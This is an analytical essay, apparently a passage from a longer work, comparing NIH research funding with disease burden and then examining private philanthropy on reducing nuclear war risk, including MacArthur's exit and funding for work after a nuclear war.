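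Existing commitments explain some of this inertia. NIH's *Setting Research Priorities at the National Institutes of Health*, a booklet from about 2001, notes that grants to individual researchers last four years on average, so only part of each year's budget is available for new work. But four-year grants can't explain a pattern that lasted more than twenty years. Ballreich and colleagues think a more important reason may be that researchers who have spent their careers on a disease argue for keeping its funding. Lichtenberg, an economist, also found that NIH's older institutes tend to have larger budgets.

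### One grant in several categories

All these studies depend on NIH's figures for spending by disease, which don't add up to its budget because NIH counts a project's full cost in every category it appears under. NIH gives the example of an imaginary project on depression in older men with diabetes, which could appear under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million and appeared under all four, it would add $4 million to the sum of the categories.

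Such overlap is normal. *National Institutes of Health* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that the average project falls into five or six categories, while 3% to 5% of projects fall into none. Some categories are entirely contained in others, as breast cancer is in cancer. NIH officials told GAO that the system was not designed to estimate spending on one disease without double counting. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2025) adds that the agency doesn't expressly budget by category. After NIH has funded projects, a computer sorts them by searching their descriptions for relevant terms.

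HIV/AIDS stands out most in every comparison, but its spending is counted differently from that of most other diseases because special budget rules exempt it and a few other categories from the standard process. This difference alone is unlikely to explain why its budget is more than ten times its proportional share.

Dividing this money by DALYs creates another problem, because the funding categories overlap but the DALY categories don't. A grant can count towards both depression and suicide, whereas the Global Burden of Disease study, the usual source of DALYs, assigns each death to exactly one cause and counts suicides only under self-harm. In 2019, self-harm accounted for 1.9 million DALYs among Americans and depression for 2.7 million. Moving all the self-harm DALYs to depression would raise depression's burden by about 70%. Not every suicide is due to depression, so the right correction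 is smaller, but any correction would make depression look even more underfunded.

Funding does not follow burden more closely when it is measured with a better accounting method. NIH introduced its computerised method with figures for 2007, and Gillum and colleagues compared it with the old one for that year. DALYs explained 34% of the variation in funding under the old method and 27% under the new one.

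### The 10/90 gap

The mismatch is larger for the world as a whole. The Commission on Health Research for Development, an international panel, drew attention to it in 1990. Campaigners later called it the "10/90 gap", meaning that less than 10% of the world's health research spending goes to conditions that cause 90% of the burden. At exactly 10% and 90%, the conditions that cause the other 10% of the burden would get 81 times as much money per DALY as the rest. The phrase is as much a slogan as a measurement, but Wang writes that the gap persists.

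Neglected diseases mainly affect people in poorer countries. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the 2024 report of the G-FINDER survey, puts funding for research on them at $4.17 billion in 2023, almost the same as in 2022 but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Tuberculosis received $806 million, or 19% of the total, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). The remaining amount, about $3.36 billion, covered HIV, malaria and all other neglected diseases.

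NIH funding is uneven even among the three best-known diseases in this group. In 2019 NIH spent $3,037 million on HIV, $488 million on tuberculosis and $196 million on malaria, so HIV got more than four fifths of the total for the three. Tuberculosis and malaria each caused about 1.9% of the world's DALYs that year, so tuberculosis got about two and a half times as much NIH money per DALY as malaria. Part of this difference may arise because the burden study counts the death of someone with both HIV and tuberculosis only under HIV. To explain all of it, tuberculosis's true burden would have to be about two and a half times the official figure.

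The choice of whose burden to count matters even more. Americans lost only about 25,000 DALYs to tuberculosis in 2019, so NIH spent roughly $19,500 on it per American DALY, compared with $22 for COPD. Tuberculosis research looks heavily overfunded if only American health counts, but governments agreed at the United Nations in 2023 on a target of $5 billion a year for research on the disease, and actual spending is about a sixth of that, according to TB Alliance, which develops tuberculosis drugs.

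Neither a target nor a proportional share shows how much research is worth funding. The previous G-FINDER report, Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024), says there is still no good measure of how much is "enough". It gives an early estimate that each dollar spent on neglected disease research returns more than $100. An estimate published a few months later put the return at more than $400. Even if one of these estimates is right, it is an average for a whole portfolio, and the next dollar spent on malaria research could return far more or far less.

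### The case for unequal funding

NIH has never claimed to divide its money by burden of disease. Varmus told Congress in 1999 that public health need was one of its five criteria for funding. The others were scientific quality, the best opportunities for progress, a diverse range of projects, and the people and laboratories research requires. He concluded that nobody should expect a perfect correlation between funding and burden.

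#### Scientific opportunity

A disease can do great harm while researchers have no promising way to attack it. NIH argues that spending more on such a disease is wasteful, especially if there are too few qualified scientists. In the three-factor framework, the disease is high in importance but low in tractability.

Ballreich and colleagues reply that opportunities should change over time. A discovery can suddenly make one disease easier to study, while researchers pursuing another line of work run out of ideas. They find it hard to believe that the relative chances of a breakthrough were the same in 2019 as in 2008 or 1996. This is a strong argument against the claim that opportunity explains the overall pattern, but it doesn't show that any particular disease has the wrong budget.

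Opportunity also depends partly on earlier funding. Varmus described how NIH attracts scientists to a neglected subject by advertising money for it, holding workshops and paying for training. If NIH funds little research on COPD for twenty years, few scientists will specialise in it, and NIH will receive few strong proposals. It could then reasonably reject most COPD proposals every year, even though sustained funding would have produced better ones.

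#### Basic research that serves many diseases

Much of the research NIH funds isn't specific to any one disease. Its booklet says that, on average, slightly more than half of each institute's budget supports the best proposals regardless of whether they apply to a specific disease. For example, NIH made fewer grants specifically for heart attacks than for the biology of heart muscle and fats, which is also important for treating heart attacks. Varmus's best example was AIDS itself, for which scientists developed effective treatments with the help of much earlier cancer research on viruses in chickens and mice.

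AIDS research has since helped with other diseases. Carter and Gevorkian credit it with helping to develop similar drugs against hepatitis C and with discoveries about the immune system. AIDS research is partly multi-purpose spending, like the biosecurity programmes that help against both attacks and ordinary outbreaks, so comparing its funding with the burden of AIDS alone undervalues it.

If the 2006 money had been divided in proportion to disease burden in the United States, AIDS would have received about $250 million, or 9% of what it got. For this defence to work, benefits outside the United States or for other diseases would have to justify the other 91%. Some of those benefits are certainly large, since AIDS does far more harm in poorer countries. But when Gillum and colleagues repeated their analysis with the worldwide burden, AIDS still got more than expected. Defenders would also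 need to explain why AIDS research helps with other diseases so much more than depression research does.

#### Burden that past research has reduced

If research leads to a good treatment, the disease's burden falls and its research then looks overfunded. Perinatal conditions, which harm babies around the time of birth, may be an example. Their DALYs fell by 55% between the two rounds of the NIH comparison, while their funding grew roughly in line with the whole budget. Their funding went from $124 million below the expected level to $297 million above it. An analyst who saw only the later figure might conclude that NIH had overspent on these conditions, even though earlier spending may have helped to reduce their burden.

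A past success, however, doesn't show that more research is needed. Doctors can keep using a drug after its inventors move on to another disease. Carter and Gevorkian suggest that breast cancer is overfunded because research on it made great progress and nobody then moved the money elsewhere. The case for continuing is stronger for an infectious disease. HIV can become resistant to drugs, so scientists may need to find new ones just to keep the burden from rising. Slides on NIH's strategic plan, from COSSA (2015), also mention the value of eradicating a pandemic, which could be far greater than the harm it does in one year.

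#### Work that others pay for

NIH might also spend little on a disease because other funders spend a lot on it. In 2006, American drug and biotechnology companies spent 1.6 times as much on research as NIH did. *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009) found that industry was the main funder in five of the eight areas of medicine it examined. NIH was the main funder for HIV, other infectious diseases and cancer. An unusually large NIH budget for AIDS may therefore partly make up for lower company spending.

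Gillum and colleagues answer that almost half of the companies' money went to clinical trials, which they think are less likely to benefit the public widely. They could not find industry spending by disease, so their study doesn't show whether companies filled the gap for depression or COPD. The gaps they report are in one funder's budget, and total spending on a disease could be much larger.

Research may not be the best way to reduce some kinds of harm. Wang points out that transport departments can prevent road injuries with safer roads, lower speed limits and seat belt rules. That makes the $691 million shortfall for injuries less worrying. Smoking causes much of the harm from lung cancer and COPD, and Gillum and colleagues note that effective ways to reduce smoking already exist. Depression is different because no comparable programme would prevent most cases.

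Wang also objects to proportional funding on moral grounds. Back and neck pain cause 3.4% of the world's DALYs, almost as much as malaria and tuberculosis together (3.8%), so a proportional rule would give back and neck pain nearly as much research money as those two diseases combined. Many people would rather help the smaller number who may die than the larger number in pain. That preference could justify spending more on AIDS than on a milder condition with the same DALYs, but it does less to justify the low budget for lung cancer, which killed 181,000 people in North America in 2004.

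### When the total rises or falls

In fiscal 1999 Congress began to double NIH's budget over five years. From 1996 to 2006, the budget grew from $11.9 billion to $28.5 billion. If a larger total had filled the gaps, funding would have followed burden more closely by 2006. Instead, the share of variation that DALYs explained fell from 39% to 33%, and the largest shortfalls grew (both columns are in 2006 dollars):

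| Condition | Above or below expected, 1996 | Above or below expected, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | +$1,664m | +$2,474m |
| Diabetes | +$197m | +$390m |
| Depression | −$178m | −$719m |
| Injuries | −$113m | −$691m |
| COPD | −$101m | −$613m |

Some of the growth in these shortfalls was unavoidable, because gaps in dollars grow even when every budget grows at the same rate. But NIH's budget grew only 2.4-fold, before adjusting for inflation, while the shortfall for depression grew fourfold and those for injuries and COPD grew sixfold. The two studies used burden figures for different groups of countries, which could explain part of the change. Some of the new money also went to purposes that disease categories don't capture well. By 2006, NIH was spending $1.8 billion on three new centres, research that cuts across its institutes, and training awards.

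In 2009 Congress gave NIH extra money to stimulate the economy, outside the normal budget process. This was a chance to fund diseases that usually got little, but Ballreich and colleagues found that the money was divided among the 46 diseases much as usual.

A disease's share of NIH funding does change when Congress insists. NIH's spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2,398 million in 2019, in 2019 dollars. That increase equaled 86% of the total increase for all 46 diseases. Total spending rose 10%, but spending on the other 45 diseases combined rose only about 1.4%, so the total alone would badly mislead a reader about what happened to most diseases.

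Carter and Gevorkian criticise the increase in dementia funding because dementia's share of the disease burden had hardly changed. But dementia had been funded at almost exactly the expected level in 2006, and it may have needed more than that if the science was promising. Their stronger objection is that the money arrived so quickly that some researchers added a mention of Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it, so recorded spending on the disease grew faster than actual research on it.

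A falling total can also hide increases. NIH's funding fell by 0.8% in fiscal 2024, to $47.3 billion, but Congress directed increases to dementia and mental health, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Funding for the rest of the agency's work therefore fell by more than the overall cut.

Changes since then are harder to trace by disease. In June 2025, NIH published no category estimates for fiscal 2025 or 2026 because the administration's priorities were changing. A year later, NIH (2026) released actual spending for 2025 in 332 categories, using a new method that reduces double counting. Some categories therefore appear to have lost money when only the accounting changed. Where the new method makes a difference of 2% or more, NIH gives recalculated figures for 2023 and 2024 in parentheses. In those categories, a real cut can be identified only by comparing 2025 spending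 with the recalculated figures.

Cuts can also reduce research on some diseases more than others, even if nobody chooses which ones. Suppose every grant lasts four years, so that a quarter of the money becomes available each year, and NIH must cut its budget by 5% without breaking any commitments. The whole cut then comes out of new grants, which fall by 20%. Existing grants can sustain research for a while on a disease that hundreds of established laboratories study, but there may be almost no existing grants for a disease that scientists have only just begun to study.

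## Private funding for work on nuclear war

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year and US government spending at $63.4 billion. The government money pays for building, maintaining and operating nuclear forces. People disagree about whether this spending reduces or increases the danger of nuclear war, whereas few doubt that medical research reduces disease. Foundations mostly pay for research, policy advice, public campaigns and unofficial talks between rival countries.

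### Does deterrence count as work on the risk?

Governments with nuclear weapons say they keep them mainly to deter attacks. If a donor counts spending on deterrence as work on the risk of nuclear war, the field gets more than twice as much as US biodefence, but without that spending it gets less than a five-hundredth as much. The two nuclear totals differ by a factor of about 1,350, or 6.3 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

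The case for counting deterrence is that an attacker who expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. Allies who trust American protection also have less reason to build their own bombs. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises between nuclear-armed rivals.

The opposing argument is that deterrence depends on accurate warnings and careful leaders, and the Cold War included several near misses. One country's new missiles can also prompt a rival to build more, which makes an accident more likely. Toma adds that governments pursue narrow national interests even though a nuclear war would harm everyone, and that a US president can order a launch alone.

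As with other rare disasters, the historical record can't settle the matter. Eighty years without a nuclear war would be only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with a risk of 1%, and the record doesn't show how much of the safety came from deterrence. According to an analysis from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, we often don't know whether even reducing arsenals would be good or bad overall.

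Adjusting spending for quality doesn't solve this problem, because people disagree even about whether the weight on deterrence should be positive or negative. A negative weight could make the field's total negative, which makes no sense in the three-factor formula.

Treating deterrence as a factor in the size of the risk, and measuring neglectedness by the funding for the particular work a donor might support, is more useful. A foundation considering talks between India and Pakistan needs to know who else funds such talks, and the cost of a missile submarine doesn't help with that. Government budgets still matter because foundations can influence them. If private research led the United States to spend 0.1% of its nuclear budget more wisely, it would improve the use of more money than all foundations give to work on nuclear war in a year.

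Securing nuclear material is less controversial, since keeping plutonium and highly enriched uranium away from thieves reduces the risk on almost any view of deterrence. But some spending on this work is counted under other fields. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) describes an agreement, which ended in 2013, for Russia to dilute 500 tons of weapons uranium and sell it as fuel for American power stations. An accountant would probably record the purchases as energy spending.

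Grouping grants by label can also add money for unrelated work to a spending total. In May 2026, The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and Temasek Trust announced a "Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy", which supports nuclear energy. Founders Pledge belongs to this coalition and also funds work on nuclear war, so an analyst could easily count both kinds of grant in one total.

### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

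The MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear work since the 1980s. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. By comparison, Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large funder in the field, gave just over $160 million in the four decades after 1983.

MacArthur aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks everywhere. It funded work on securing the material and on the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons. It hoped for a stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a global agreement on material by 2030. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the programme was one of several "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review.

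MacArthur hired Gienapp and colleagues' firm to evaluate the programme, and they found some short-term success. Grantees kept rival governments talking and contributed to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to a decision to study low-enriched fuel for US naval submarines. But the evaluators saw no clear way for the programme to reach its goals for 2025 or 2030. The United States had left several agreements, including the one that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the strategy began.

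MacArthur told its grantees in early 2021 that it would leave the field. Its staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater write in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they couldn't see how the programme would reach its ambitious goals in time.

This was a judgement about how achievable one very ambitious goal was. It was weaker evidence against the grants themselves, because the evaluators described much of the grants' effect as "palliative", meaning that they slowed a decline. If the treaties would have collapsed faster without this work, the grants may have been very valuable even though conditions got worse. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, suggest that departing funders may have given too little weight to the size of the nuclear danger. Both work for PAX sapiens, an organisation that funds nuclear projects and runs its own, so they have an interest in the field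 getting more money.

#### How much of the field did MacArthur fund?

MacArthur gave about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, by Toma's count. That is 32% of her $47 million, but MacArthur itself estimated its share at about 45% of private funding for civil society groups. The share depends heavily on the year, as these totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map show. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists them:

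| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues | $15m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9m | 33% |
| 2017 | $72.9m | 21% |
| 2018 | $83.7m | 18% |
| 2019 | $49.8m | 30% |
| 2020 | $33.5m | 45% |
| 2021 | $27.2m | 55% |

Funding fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Some of the fall may reflect the timing of large multi-year grants, and the latest figures may have been incomplete. But the field had been losing funders for much longer. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994.

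The rise in total funding before 2018 was also misleading. After changing its strategy in 2017, MacArthur put more money into protecting treaties and stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan. The field's total peaked the following year, even though work on one of the most dangerous rivalries had lost a major funder.

#### What happened to the grantees

MacArthur left the field gradually, making 52 final grants worth about $30 million. Toma expected these grants, together with about $10 million a year from Longview Philanthropy, to keep the field's total roughly steady until the end of 2023. She then expected it to settle at about $42 million a year, only $5 million less than before. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge gave a figure of $32 million, which matches Toma's without Longview's contribution. He pointed out that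 the film *Oppenheimer* cost about three times as much.

Even if Longview had replaced every dollar, the money would not necessarily have gone to the same organisations or work. Toma found that several of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders. A group that gets a tenth of its income from a departing foundation can probably cut costs and carry on, but one that gets nine tenths may have to close, and its experts may leave the field for good.

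The final programme also paid for different work. It had four aims: to bring new people into the field, to challenge the theory of deterrence, to address the security risks of expanding nuclear power to combat climate change, and to support core organisations and diplomatic dialogues. Only the last was mainly meant to sustain existing work.

The MacArthur Foundation reports in its own review, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, that many core organisations made progress in finding new money, but it acknowledges that it left the field at a time of heightened nuclear risk. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that, of the fields MacArthur was leaving, the nuclear field faced the most acute problems.

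#### New money since 2025

In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a new group of funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. It started with up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). The other founding members were Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. If the whole sum lasts two years, it comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. The members might have spent some of it on nuclear work anyway.

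Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined at the same time. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million, over twelve times what the consortium awarded. This gap is better evidence than a low spending total that the field could use more money, although a promising proposal can still fail.

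New funding has not simply replaced MacArthur's programme. None of the 12 project titles mentions plutonium, enriched uranium or the production of nuclear fuel, which were central to that programme. Such work may continue elsewhere, though. Carnegie, for example, has separately given Princeton University $800,000 for technical research on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Before, during and after a nuclear war

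Work on nuclear war can aim to prevent the first use of a weapon, to limit a war that has begun, or to help people survive the aftermath. In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, Ruhl calls everything after first use "right of boom". This includes negotiating a ceasefire, protecting civilians and producing emergency food, while treaties, disarmament campaigns and efforts to stop the spread of weapons come before first use. Hotlines and deterrence can help at more than one stage, since a country may still be able to deter a second strike after the first.

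Ruhl argues that the later stages matter because most of the harm comes from the largest wars. If a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, the war would be 10,000 times as bad. Donors also can't be sure that any particular form of prevention works, so he recommends some spending that would still help if prevention failed.

Suppose the chance of first use of nuclear weapons is 1% a year, half of the resulting wars become all-out wars, and an all-out war kills a billion people, half of them through famine. The expected toll of all-out war is then 5 million deaths a year. Reducing the chance of either first use or escalation by a tenth would save 500,000 lives a year on average, and preventing a tenth of the famine deaths would save 250,000. Preventing first use would also prevent smaller wars. With these illustrative numbers, the three stages are similar in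 importance, and the best choice depends mainly on the cost of each improvement and how much others already spend on it.

#### How little goes to the later stages

Ruhl searched the grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, the database behind the funding map, and added some from other sources. He concluded that work on the later stages gets at most one thirtieth of private nuclear funding. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share was even that high.

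The published list suggests a slightly higher share. The grants that Ruhl marks as clearly belonging to the later stages date from 2017 to 2022 and total about $13.5 million. At Toma's average of $47 million a year, the whole field would have received $282 million in those six years, so the share is about 1 in 21. Ruhl's estimate, which he calls a first attempt, may be lower because he used a longer period or a larger total. By either estimate, the share is only a few percent.

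We can also divide the $13.5 million by the kind of work it supported:

| Work | Grants, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|
| Limiting a war | $1.0m |
| Studying the effects on climate and society | $8.0m |
| Producing food afterwards | $4.5m |

Work on limiting a war received the least funding, although several grants that Ruhl marks as unclear might belong in that category. More than four fifths of the money came from Good Ventures and its partner Open Philanthropy.

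Governments do some of this work too. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, studies how to fight one and end it, but secrecy makes its spending on this impossible to count. Acton says its officers think mainly about how to win, which leaves room for outsiders to study how each side might interpret the other's actions. He also thinks outsiders are more likely to influence policy on a subject officials already care about.

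Ruhl treats the 30-to-1 imbalance as a possible multiplier for a donor's impact, if all else is equal. In the flood example's terms, the next dollar does about 29 times as much good in the later stages as in prevention only if their combined weight equals prevention's. If they have a tenth of its weight, the next dollar does about three times as much good there. If they have less than a 29th, it does more good in prevention, even though the later stages receive far less money.

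The consortium's first round was more balanced. About $1.3 million went to limiting a war, including wargames about limited nuclear strikes and a study of whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, and $0.5 million went to modelling the effects of a war. Judging by the titles and Carnegie's descriptions, the later stages got about a third of the money. But no project was about food or protecting civilians. Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* lists three priorities for the second round: escalation and crises, verification, and governance and expertise. Surviving the aftermath isn't among them. The consortium expects to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter 2026.

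#### Food after a nuclear winter

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Toma cites a 2019 study which predicted that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would reduce sunlight at the surface by 20% to 35% and cool the world by 2°C to 5°C, with recovery taking more than ten years. Plant growth on land would fall by 15% to 30%, and people could starve in countries that took no part in the war.

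A country can prepare to produce food after a nuclear war without an agreement with its rivals, and the preparations would also help after other disasters. Open Philanthropy gave Penn State University about $3.1 million over four years to study food production after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a supervolcano eruption. The researchers planned to look for plants that could grow in the new climate and to study how households and markets would respond. ALLFED, a non-profit that works on feeding people after global catastrophes, received another $1.3 million between 2017 and 2022.

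The value of work on emergency food depends on how severe a nuclear winter would be. Scientists strongly disagree about that, and some models show much less cooling than others. If only one large war in ten would cause a severe winter, emergency food could be expected to save a tenth as many people in such winters as it would if every large war caused one. Better climate research could therefore help a donor decide how much to spend on food.

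#### Would it work, and could it backfire?

Some funders may think the later stages are hopeless because any nuclear war would escalate until both sides were destroyed. Ruhl replies that nobody knows this, since no such war has happened, and that limiting a war might be easier than preventing one. That is a good reason to fund research, but not yet a large programme. If realistic wargames nearly always ended in all-out war, a donor would have found out fairly cheaply that the money was better spent elsewhere. The objection applies much less to work on food, because people would need food most if every attempt to limit the war had failed.

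Other critics fear that such work would make nuclear war more likely, because leaders who think they can control a war or protect their people may take greater risks. Two scholars whom Ruhl himself quotes give this fear some support. They say that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control escalation, and that this doubt restrains China's leaders from even limited use of nuclear weapons.

Ruhl answers that preparation is still useful against accidents, which can happen even when leaders want to avoid war. Civil defence might also deter an attacker by making the results of an attack harder to predict. In the 1960s a US official, Steuart Pittman, proposed that the Americans and Soviets cooperate on civil defence, which might have reduced the fear that one side was preparing to strike.

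If a programme prevents 20% of the deaths in a war, it saves lives overall unless it makes war more than 25% more likely, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If it prevents only 2%, an increase of just over 2% cancels the benefit. The danger of making war more likely seems a stronger objection to some kinds of preparation than to others. Shelters for one country's cities seem more likely to encourage its leaders to take risks than research that any country could use to feed its people.

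According to a comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, past spending makes the later stages look more neglected than they are, because governments would probably spend heavily on them once a war began. Governments would also know more by then, such as who was fighting and why. This argument is stronger for food than for limiting a war, because a famine could last for years, while a small nuclear war might become a large one within hours. But some of the work on food has to be done before a war, because researchers may need several growing seasons to find out which crops survive in cold and dim conditions, and people would need food during the first season.
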